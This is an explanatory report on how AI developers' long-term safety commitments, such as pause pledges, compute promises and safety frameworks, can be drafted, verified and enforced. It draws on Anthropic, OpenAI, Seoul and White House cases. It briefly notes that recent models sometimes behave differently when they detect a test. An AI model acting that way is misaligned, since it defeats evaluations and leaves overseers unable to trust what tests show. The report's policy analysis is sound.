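# Long-Term, Hard-to-Verify Commitments by AI Developers: How to Make, Check and Enforce Them

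## What makes a promise long-horizon and hard to verify

Companies that build artificial intelligence often make public promises. Some fall due immediately, such as a promise to publish test results for a model about to go on sale. Others concern conditions that may not arise for years, such as a model being able to help someone build a biological weapon. A commitment here means a promise by a developer or a government about what it will do later, whether or not the law enforces it. Since 2023, frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day) have set out many of their commitments in safety frameworks, which are published policies on the safeguards that different model capabilities require. These documents matter because little else constrains the strongest systems, and Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls voluntary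 commitments the mechanism that actually governs them.

One of the earliest such promises came from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training before a model's capability outstripped the company's security against theft or escape. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. It specified the safeguards for ASL-3 but left ASL-4 undefined, promising to write the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model.

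When Anthropic published its pause promise, nobody could tell what it was worth. The promise placed almost no immediate burden on Anthropic, which assured customers in the announcement that current uses of Claude would not change. A company that fully intended to pause and one with no such intention could have published the same text and kept training in the same way. The difference would show only if a model approached ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready, and only to someone who knew how capable the model was and how good the safeguards were. Readers even disagreed about what the text required. Anthropic described a temporary pause as an implicit requirement, but a critical LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, argued that the policy did not strictly require one, and its writer did not expect one. Anthropic has since dropped the promise, and its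 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a safety roadmap and risk reports instead.

### Delay and verifiability

Two separate properties made that promise difficult to judge, and one is delay. A commitment is long-horizon if its benefit, or the moment that tests it, comes years after the developer makes it. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published that December, OpenAI made an equivalent promise to continue developing a model only if its risk, after safeguards, scored "high" or lower on a scale that ended in "critical". Until August 2026, OpenAI rated its models no higher than "high" for cyberattack capability. Then, more than two and a half years after the promise, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra.

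OpenAI had meanwhile rewritten the promise, so the version that was finally tested differed slightly from the original. In 2023 a model counted as critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lowered this threshold to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards fit for the critical level.

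The other property is poor verifiability, which comes in degrees. A commitment is observable if an outsider can see whether the developer kept it, and verifiable if the outsider can also prove this to a court or other referee. Suppose a company promises to make safety research a priority and then lets its safety team shrink by half. Journalists and former employees may see what has happened, but a judge would have no standard for deciding whether the company broke its promise. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, lists three conditions for accountability: outsiders can see the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. Observability meets only the first condition, because the body judging the case also needs proof.

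Even with full access to a model, it may be impossible to prove that a promise about its capabilities has been kept. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. By contrast, as Rost points out, tests of an AI model can show that a capability is present but cannot prove it absent, and recent models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test.

Promises that take a long time to play out are often hard to verify, but either property can occur without the other. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish details of their risk thresholds before another summit in early 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Anyone could check by looking for the documents. In September 2026 the heads of six companies signed a White House accord with four layers of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety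 Accord* lists these as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The internal controls should operate from the start, but outsiders see little of them. Outsiders can confirm fairly easily that a committee exists, but its value may become clear only years later, in a dispute with management.

| | Outsiders can check it easily | Outsiders can hardly check it |
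|---|---|---|
| Benefit or test comes soon | Publish risk thresholds before the next summit (Seoul, 2024) | Monitor models for dangerous capabilities during training (White House accord, 2026) |
| Benefit or test lies years off | Keep an independent board committee on safety (White House accord, 2026) | Stop training if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic, 2023) |

Outsiders can check a short-term promise by waiting to see whether it is kept, and a promise about visible actions by watching for them. Neither method helps much with the pause promise, so anyone deciding whether to trust it has to look at its wording, the developer's incentives and whatever inspection the developer has agreed to.

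### Time inconsistency

Delay also causes a problem that economists call time inconsistency. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that even if a promise was the best one to make, keeping it may no longer be the best choice when it falls due.

Their everyday example is a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds houses there, and the government announces that it will never pay for dams or levees. If people believe the announcement, they build elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is worth the cost, and a government that does what is best at that moment will build the levees. People can foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the levees. It ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid, even though it may have been sincere and never stopped caring about the public's welfare.

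The general argument needs two periods. Call the government's policies π₁ and π₂, the public's decisions x₁ and x₂, and social welfare S. People look ahead, so their early decision depends on the later policy they expect: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). Their later decision depends on what they did before and on both policies: x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that plans everything in the first period counts the direct effects of π₂ in the second period, and also its effect on x₁ through expectations. At the margin, that second effect is

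(∂X₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

A government that chooses again in the second period treats x₁ as fixed and ignores this term. Its choice therefore differs from the original plan unless the term is zero, which happens if expected policy does not affect early decisions or if changing those decisions would not affect welfare. In the flood plain example, the term is large because the purpose of refusing to build levees was to influence where people built.

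The result does not depend on bad faith. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) stresses that it can arise even when government and citizens share the same aims and no unforeseen shock occurs. It does not require short-sightedness either, since Kydland and Prescott assume a policymaker who takes the entire future into account. Present bias, which means giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, is therefore a separate failing.

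A promise to pause training has the same structure. Suppose, to use invented figures, that outsiders' trust is worth 10 to a developer, because regulators hold off, cautious researchers take jobs there and customers sign contracts. Suppose a pause would leave the developer worse off by 6, after subtracting any harm to itself that the pause prevents. Promising and later pausing then yields 4, while promising nothing yields 0, so the promise is worth making. But once a model reaches the trigger, the event or measured level at which the commitment begins to bind, the developer already has its 10 and would lose 6 by pausing, so it does better to continue. Outsiders who foresee this will withhold their trust from the beginning. The developer then gets 0, although it would have preferred the 4 and the outsiders would have preferred the pause.

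A penalty of more than 6 for continuing would give the developer a reason to keep its promise. That penalty could be a fine or the loss of trust that the developer still needs for its next product. But outsiders cannot withdraw their trust over a breach they cannot see, and a court cannot impose a fine without proof. These remedies for time inconsistency therefore fail when a promise is hard to verify.

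The flood plain example differs from AI development in two ways. Kydland and Prescott's government wants what its citizens want, while an AI developer also wants to protect its profits. AI research also produces many real surprises. A developer may abandon a promise because it never cared much about it, or because it has learned that the trigger was badly chosen. In the second case, even the people who relied on the promise might want it changed.

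### Four kinds of promise and their breaches

What counts as a breach depends on the form of the promise. Developers' promises fall into four kinds: conditional, resource, structural and standing.

A conditional promise has the form "if a trigger is reached, then we will act". The developer breaches it by reaching the trigger and failing to act, and arguably also by neglecting the tests that would reveal the trigger. OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge whether a developer has kept such a promise. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold, but let some Astra training continue under stricter security. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite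 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was also rewriting its safety framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Fadilpašić reported Astra's release on 4 September, about a month after the pause, in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026).

It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its word. The 2025 text requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides when it has done so, overseen by a board committee. "Cannot rule out" is also weaker than a finding that Astra had reached the critical level. OpenAI says it paused, but nearly all the evidence about the pause comes from OpenAI.

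In a resource promise, the developer commits to spend or reserve a certain amount, and breaks the promise if it falls short by the end of the stated period. A shortfall can only be identified if the promise states an amount. The Seoul signatories agreed to "continually invest" in their ability to manage risk, according to the text reproduced in ETO's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and to assign "sufficient resources" to internal governance, according to Freshfields' summary. A referee would struggle to call even a very small budget a clear breach of either phrase. If the promise stated a share of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, an auditor could at least compare that share with the usage records.

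Structural promises concern who controls the company, or who must agree to certain decisions. In 2023 Anthropic promised that its board would approve any change to the scaling policy after consulting the Long Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in choosing the company's directors. The company would break this promise if it changed the policy without the vote or the consultation, but not if the board heard the Trust's objections and overruled them. Outsiders would seldom learn which had happened. A company can also keep such a body in name while taking away its powers, so a carefully drafted promise would specify those powers.

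A standing promise is a promise never to do something, or always to keep something in place. One lapse on any day breaches it. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and a more complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified. Still, if "never" had its ordinary meaning, withdrawing the promise was itself a breach. A company that wants to be able to reconsider should attach a date or a condition to its promise instead.

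### Who makes promises to whom

Safety frameworks are mainly promises to the public, which can do little about a breach except complain or buy elsewhere. Developers also make promises to governments, which can respond to a breach with legislation. Developers made such promises at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let US officials evaluate new models before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Developers make promises to their staff too. In the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic committed to a process for employees to report possible non-compliance anonymously. Employees are often the only people outside management who can see a breach. Investors read the same public statements as everyone else, but those in a listed company may be able to sue if the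 statements misled them.

Governments also make promises to each other. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a British government press release, records the agreement of 27 nations in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risk. Governments make promises to developers too, and these promises suffer from time inconsistency just as developers' own do. Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if everyone may copy it, so people would invent less if the government could not bind itself to protect patents. Similarly, a developer that hands over an unreleased model depends on officials to keep the developer's secrets later. Outsiders cannot assess such bargains if the terms are secret. Partly for this reason, a coalition asked the White House in September 2026 to release its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier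 models, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026).

### The case for and against voluntary promises

Most of these promises are voluntary, and there is a reasonable case for that. A company can adopt a policy without waiting for a legislature and correct it when it turns out to be wrong. Good rules are hard to write in advance for a technology that nobody understands well, and Wildeford argues that voluntary practice lets lawmakers see which measures work before writing them into law. In aviation, for example, airlines adopted safety practices that later became the basis of federal regulation. Voluntary practice can also carry legal weight without a statute, because courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what others in its industry do.

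The case against voluntary commitments is that a company faces few consequences for breaking them. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* calls them unenforceable and warns that profit-seeking can erode them. Competition makes this worse because each developer gains by cutting corners while the others are careful, even though all may be better off if all are careful. The 2026 White House accord did not change this. It created no new legal requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Rost rates voluntary commitments as "failing" on accountability, the lowest of four grades, though this is one analyst's judgement.

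A reader who replied to the Center for AI Safety pointed out that a company that abandons a promise looks untrustworthy to regulators and its own employees, and may face claims for deceptive advertising if it used the promise to sell a product. Large organisations also find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures once they exist. These deterrents are real, but most of them depend on somebody noticing the breach.

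The argument for flexibility is therefore most convincing when a promise is tested early and in public, because companies and lawmakers can learn from the result and try again. With a long-horizon promise, they can learn little before the trigger arrives, which is also when the developer gains most from being free to withdraw. Wildeford gives the example of a dam at Austin, Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Wildeford doubts that the first serious failure of an advanced AI system would be small enough to learn from in that way.

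## Writing a promise so that a breach can be recognised

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team meant to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. This promise is far more exact than the "sufficient resources" of the Seoul signatories, since it contains a number, a baseline and a period. Yet more than three years later, outsiders cannot prove whether OpenAI kept it.

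### OpenAI's 20% promise

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, days after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, 2024). The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said the company never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. These sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former employee, gave the Senate a similar account.

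Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported a more precise figure in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its resources at 1 to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

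OpenAI's main public answer was about what the promise covered. In July 2024 five senators wrote to ask whether the company would honour it and, if not, what percentage it was actually devoting to safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), the company replied that it would continue to keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research "over multiple years". In a post that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the compute was for "safety efforts across the entire company". If other teams' work counts towards the 20%, a low figure for one team does not prove a breach.

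The original announcement partly supports OpenAI here. Its opening paragraph introduces the new team and dedicates the compute "to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team. Further down, however, OpenAI dedicates the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expects many teams to contribute. Leike told the podcast host Wiblin in 2023 that the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for his team. But Altman's phrase "safety efforts" is wider still, because it could include making ChatGPT harder to misuse, which the announcement described as separate work already under way.

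The timetable was just as unclear. Kahn's source listed three schedules that the team thought possible. To compare them, suppose that one year's use of all the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 equals 100 units, and that the team received 1.5 units in the first year.

| Reading | Due in year one | Total over four years | Verdict after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 units | 80 units | Breach, 18.5 units short |
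| 5% a year | 5 units | 20 units | Behind schedule, 3.5 units short |
| 1 or 2% a year for three years, then the rest | 1 or 2 units | 20 units | Roughly on schedule |

Even the figure of 1.5 units is uncertain, because the New Yorker's percentages refer to the company's compute, while the promise referred to compute secured by July 2023. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), reports that the company's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024. If the former staff had the 2024 total in mind, 1 to 2% of it would be 3 to 6 units, and the team might have been on schedule under the second reading. But Leike told Wiblin that "secured" included chips on order, which makes the 100 units larger than the 2023 total and lowers the estimate of the team's share.

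Read literally, the promise allows OpenAI to deliver nothing until shortly before July 2027. The refused requests and Murati's remark are good evidence that the company had no plan to deliver 20% to this team, but they do not establish a breach that a referee could act on.

### The drafting procedure

A drafter can avoid most of these disputes by specifying nine points: quantity, baseline, period, trigger, evidence, responsible person, milestones, exceptions and the consequence of a breach.

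A promised quantity should be measured in something the company already counts. The choice of unit matters because a company that promises chip-hours can meet its quota with its oldest chips, which do less work per hour. Promises without numbers need an equivalent, usually a list of what the beneficiary will get. In September 2026 Altman pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-level access". OpenAI then signed agreements giving four organisations access to some internal resources, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that this falls short of the pledge. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the White House accord. A list of systems and documents in the original pledge would have made it simple to compare the agreements with it.

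A percentage also needs a baseline, which can be fixed or can grow with the company. A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the roughly 1.9 gigawatts it had in 2025. Many people nevertheless understood the promise to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. Wiblin introduced it to listeners as over 20% of OpenAI's computational resources, and the senators' letter also left out the words "secured to date". A company that leaves its baseline vague can get credit for a larger promise than the one it has to keep. The drafter should also specify whether rented chips count, because some developers rent much of their capacity from other companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out.

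To define the period, the company must give a start date and an end date, and make clear whether the amount is due in every interval or only in total. The three readings in the table differ on this last point. If a promise has no end date, the company must either keep it forever or eventually withdraw it.

A resource promise can simply take effect on a set date. A conditional promise needs a measurement, someone to take it and a schedule, or the developer can put off its obligation by not testing. The LessWrong writer ptd (2026) proposes in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that developers devote 25% of compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

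The drafter should decide at the start which records will prove compliance, who keeps them and for how long. If nobody labels computing jobs by purpose when they run, an auditor cannot reliably reconstruct the share of compute used for each purpose years later. Such accounting is feasible. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives an estimate of how the company divides its compute and describes a plan to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

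A promise should assign responsibility to someone who controls the resource promised. Sutskever and Leike led the Superalignment team, but other executives decided how many chips it got. Kahn's sources said that after Sutskever left, nobody on the team had enough influence to win the argument for compute. If a promise is made only in the company's name, each executive can assume that somebody else will provide the chips. The text should name an office rather than an individual, so that the duty passes to a successor if the holder resigns.

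Interim milestones let people check sooner whether a company is keeping its promise. OpenAI already set compute budgets every quarter, so it could easily have published a quarterly target, which the team's leaders could have cited in the autumn of 2023. Without milestones, a company that is far behind can always reply that the period has not ended.

If the text lists no exceptions, a company facing a real emergency has to break its word, and afterwards it will find the next breach easier to excuse. Vague exceptions, such as "subject to business needs", cover the situations in which the promise was supposed to hold. A useful exception names an event that outsiders can confirm, requires prompt notice and expires. The drafter should also tie promised resources to a purpose rather than to a named team, because a promise to a team may lapse when the company reorganises and dissolves that team.

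Finally, a promise should state what happens if the developer misses it. Leike told the New Yorker that the compute promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI therefore got part of the benefit as soon as researchers decided to stay, and its announcement set no penalty for falling short later. The mildest consequence is publicity. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic sets public safety goals that it calls nonbinding and promises to grade its own progress towards them. A stronger consequence is a duty to make up the shortfall and add something extra, which gives the company a reason not to postpone.

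### When nobody can measure the trigger sharply

Careful drafting helps less if the trigger is a capability that researchers cannot yet measure well. Anthropic's first scaling policy relied on such triggers, and in February 2026 the company reported that they had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Its main example was biology, where its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly and easily. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that a model's risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

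One remedy is to set the trigger below the level thought dangerous. This safety margin has to cover both the test's error and the progress that models make while a study is running. Suppose, with invented numbers, that danger begins at 100 points on some scale, tests can be wrong by 4 points, models gain 2 points a month and a study takes six months. A model that scores 84 could really be at 88, and its successor could be at 100 by the time the study ends, so the trigger should be 84. The drawback is that safeguards may arrive too early, which a developer under commercial pressure will resent. A model that scores 84 could also really be at 80, ten months of progress below the danger level.

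A margin works only while test scores still differ between models. Once every new model passes nearly all the quick biology tests, developers can't use those scores to set an earlier trigger. A general index such as the one ptd proposes keeps rising, but it does not measure biological skill. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, and describes this assumption as heavily simplified.

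The drafter can require the developer to treat a model as above the threshold unless it can show that the model is below it. This rule still works when tests can no longer distinguish models above the threshold from those below it, and nobody has to wait for a slow study. Anthropic took this precautionary approach when it activated the stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI used similar reasoning in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out the critical level for Astra.

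A default is weak when the response it requires is very expensive, because the developer then has a strong motive to decide that the evidence is clear after all. Anthropic found the ASL-3 safeguards affordable, but it expects that some requirements at higher levels may be impossible for one company to meet alone. It cites a RAND report which concluded that the highest standard of security against theft was "currently not possible". Anthropic also found that a precautionary decision persuades few others, because its own uncertainty about the risk made a weak case for action by the rest of the industry.

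That temptation is the reason to have someone outside the company decide. Anthropic's 2026 policy provides for external experts, free of major conflicts of interest, to review its risk reports in certain circumstances and publish their assessment, but the company still makes the decision. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further and proposes that government-mandated assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government keep that risk below a set limit. It concedes that companies would put pressure on the assessors and that the scheme depends on finding competent ones. An outsider also faces the same saturated tests and slow studies as the developer, so without a default, an honest assessor might report that nobody knows.

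The default is therefore the most important of these remedies, because it determines what happens while it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold. An outside decider makes the default harder to evade, provided that the decider judges only whether the developer has shown that the model is below the threshold. A margin is worth adding where models do not yet score near the top of a test.

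### The example pledge

Imagine a developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute and wants to reserve a tenth of it for safety research for five years. Assume that all its chips are alike and that an hour on one costs $2.50. The developer then has 4 billion chip-hours a year, or 1 billion a quarter. It would reserve 100 million of these each quarter, worth $250 million. That comes to $1 billion a year and $5 billion in total if its spending stays constant. The pledge could read:

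1. In each quarter the Developer will reserve at least 10% of its chip-hours for safety research. The 10% applies separately to each generation of chip.
2. The Developer's chip-hours are all the hours for which it or its subsidiaries have the use of an AI chip, owned or rented, for any purpose, including serving customers.
3. The pledge runs for twenty quarters, from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031, and depends on no further condition. A surplus in one quarter does not reduce what is due in another.
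4. Safety research is work whose main purpose is to discover, understand or reduce ways in which AI models could cause severe harm. Routine monitoring of the Developer's own models does not count.
5. An hour counts as reserved only if safety researchers could book it 30 days ahead and no other work could displace theirs.
6. The Developer will log the chip type, hours, team and purpose of every computing job and keep the logs until the end of 2036. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter it will publish the percentage reserved and give the full totals to an outside auditor.
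7. The executive who approves the compute budget will sign each quarterly statement. If that post is vacant, the chief executive will sign.
8. The Developer may fall short only if a government order or an attack on its systems forces it to use reserved chips for other work. It will announce this within seven days and make up the hours within a year.
9. After any other shortfall, the Developer will reserve one and a half times the missing hours over the next two quarters, on top of the usual 10%. For any of these hours that it fails to provide, it will pay the market price to independent safety researchers.

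The promise covers all nine points of the procedure, and the quarterly statements serve as milestones. The list of exceptions can be short because the quantity is a percentage. If a fire destroys a data centre, the amount due falls along with the total.

Suppose the developer treated its safety researchers as OpenAI's team says it was treated, and gave them 1.5% of its chip-hours in the first quarter. They would receive 15 million chip-hours instead of the promised 100 million. A signed statement would reveal the breach by the end of April 2027. The developer would then owe an extra 127.5 million hours, or about $319 million if it never provided them. This assumes the logs are accurate, which an auditor would have to check, for instance by sampling them.

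The 10% pledge is also demanding. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The pledge covers all compute, including what serves customers, so if research and development used half of the total, the developer would be reserving the equivalent of 20% of its research and development compute.

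The largest gap is in clause 4, because much research makes a model both safer and more useful. Leike described reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings guide its training, as the way developers align their models. It also helps them make a chatbot that people will pay for. A developer could call such work safety research and be partly right. Excluding monitoring also matters. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports an overhead that, if it applied to all of a developer's computing, would be about a sixth of the new total. If monitoring counted, that developer could satisfy the entire pledge without doing any research.

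AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capability research, because most projects will probably mix them. It would instead require developers to publish the code and results of everything that counts towards the quota, with limited exceptions. A company that used the quota to improve its products would then pay the full cost and share the gains with its competitors. However, companies would keep their most valuable code out of these experiments, which could make the safety research less relevant to the models they sell. Alternatively, auditors could judge whether work qualifies and estimate how much the company's own models gain from it. The example pledge requires an auditor but gives nobody the final say on clause 4, so a drafter would need to add one of these mechanisms.

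The definition also affects how much a developer gives up by making the pledge. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Among the constant shares Gan tested, the developer gives up little by committing to one before anyone knows which safety methods will work, unless the safety work also advances capability.

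The pledge also leaves open where the reserved chips come from. In Gan's model, taking them from capability research delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers more time, while taking them from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Two developers could therefore both fully keep the pledge but affect the pace of AI quite differently.

It is also unclear whether the share should stay flat for five years. Gan's baseline results favour spending more on safety, relative to customers' use, early on. AI Futures Project would do the opposite, starting at about 5% and rising to perhaps 25% once the rules had been shown to work. It considers 5% low enough to tolerate even if the whole amount went to capability research. A constant 10% is easier to check than either schedule, but it would commit the developer to the same share in 2027, when its definition of safety research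 is untested, as in 2031.

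## Checking how earlier promises turned out

Clear wording makes a breach easier to recognise but does not prevent one. Before trusting a promise such as the example pledge, a reader can check how often companies have kept similar promises. This base rate gives a starting estimate of how likely the developer is to keep the new promise. The reader can then raise or lower that estimate based on the promise's details.

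To estimate a base rate for how often companies keep their promises, the reader has to decide which promises count as similar. AI developers' pledges to pause training closely resemble one another, but they are few and hardly any have come due. Companies' long-term environmental targets are less like AI promises, but hundreds have already passed their deadlines, so it makes sense to look at both groups. Before looking at any results, the reader should write down what counts as keeping a promise, and by what date, because it is tempting to make allowances for a company one already trusts. The list of promises should come from records made at the time, since a list compiled from later news will leave out those that companies quietly dropped. The reader should put dropped promises in a separate category because the result often depends on how they are counted.

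### The White House commitments of 2023

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments ranged from testing models for dangerous abilities to marking AI-generated images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies. The commitments did not specify how much a company had to do, so the researchers turned 30 excerpts into yes-or-no questions. On the promise to empower trust and safety teams, for example, a company earned a point if it named such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or authority. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, and all the authors settled the rest together.

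The average score was 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the commitments suited the first group's business better. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and averaged 74.4%. The averages of around 70% are therefore a better starting point than the overall 53.3% for judging a new promise by a frontier developer.

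Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. They differ because the introduction lists Palantir among eleven companies with a score of zero, while the results table gives it full marks. Companies also did poorly on offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering safety teams. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them.

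These scores cover only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept its promise in private. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company can have good reasons to keep its security measures secret.

Other scoring choices favoured the companies. Eight companies made no audio or image models but automatically passed all four questions about marking such content. Without those 32 passes, the average falls from 53.3% to 50%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children for its work with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

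The 53.3% is therefore the share of promised actions for which companies published enough evidence, and the share they carried out could be higher or lower. The figure is also weak evidence about long-term promises, since a company could have acted on most of these commitments within months.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The safety frameworks promised in Seoul are easier to count, because each signatory had to publish a document by a known date. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, checked the sixteen original signatories after the deadline of 10 February 2025. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. Six companies received an F, so at least four of the ten had done part of what they promised. These grades are one organisation's judgement.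 The Midas Project also found that even the better frameworks were vague about risk thresholds.

Several companies published their frameworks late. METR, the research organisation that first proposed such frameworks, counted twelve in December 2025, by which time four more companies had joined the commitments (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Ten of the twelve came from the sixteen original signatories. Of the other six, IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents, and Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had published no framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

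The base rate for this promise depends on what counts as keeping it. Six of the sixteen companies (38%) fulfilled every component by the deadline. Ten (63%) had published a safety framework by December 2025. The lower figure is the better one for a drafter who cares about the deadline.

Developers were also late in keeping an earlier promise. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let their models be tested before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to.

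The Seoul signatories promised to publish a framework. According to Freshfields, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But only eight of the twelve frameworks that METR examined set conditions for halting development.

### The pause pledges in 2026

Four of those eight frameworks came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, reported in its July 2026 index that all four companies had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold. This can be consistent with METR's count, because a framework can still contain a halting clause after the developer has made that clause depend on what competitors do.

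The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mainly from public documents. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside reviewers, most of them professors, then gave letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They judged companies against an absolute standard and chose how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators. Not every reviewer graded every area. The institute averaged the grades and kept individual ones confidential. No company scored higher than Anthropic, which received a C+.

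The finding about pauses rests on written comments by individual reviewers, not on this scoring. One judged that Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. A reviewer also wrote that OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments. The index reports only that Meta had "backslided", without identifying the passage that changed. Readers can check the claim about Anthropic by comparing versions of its policy, but there is little evidence for the claim about Meta.

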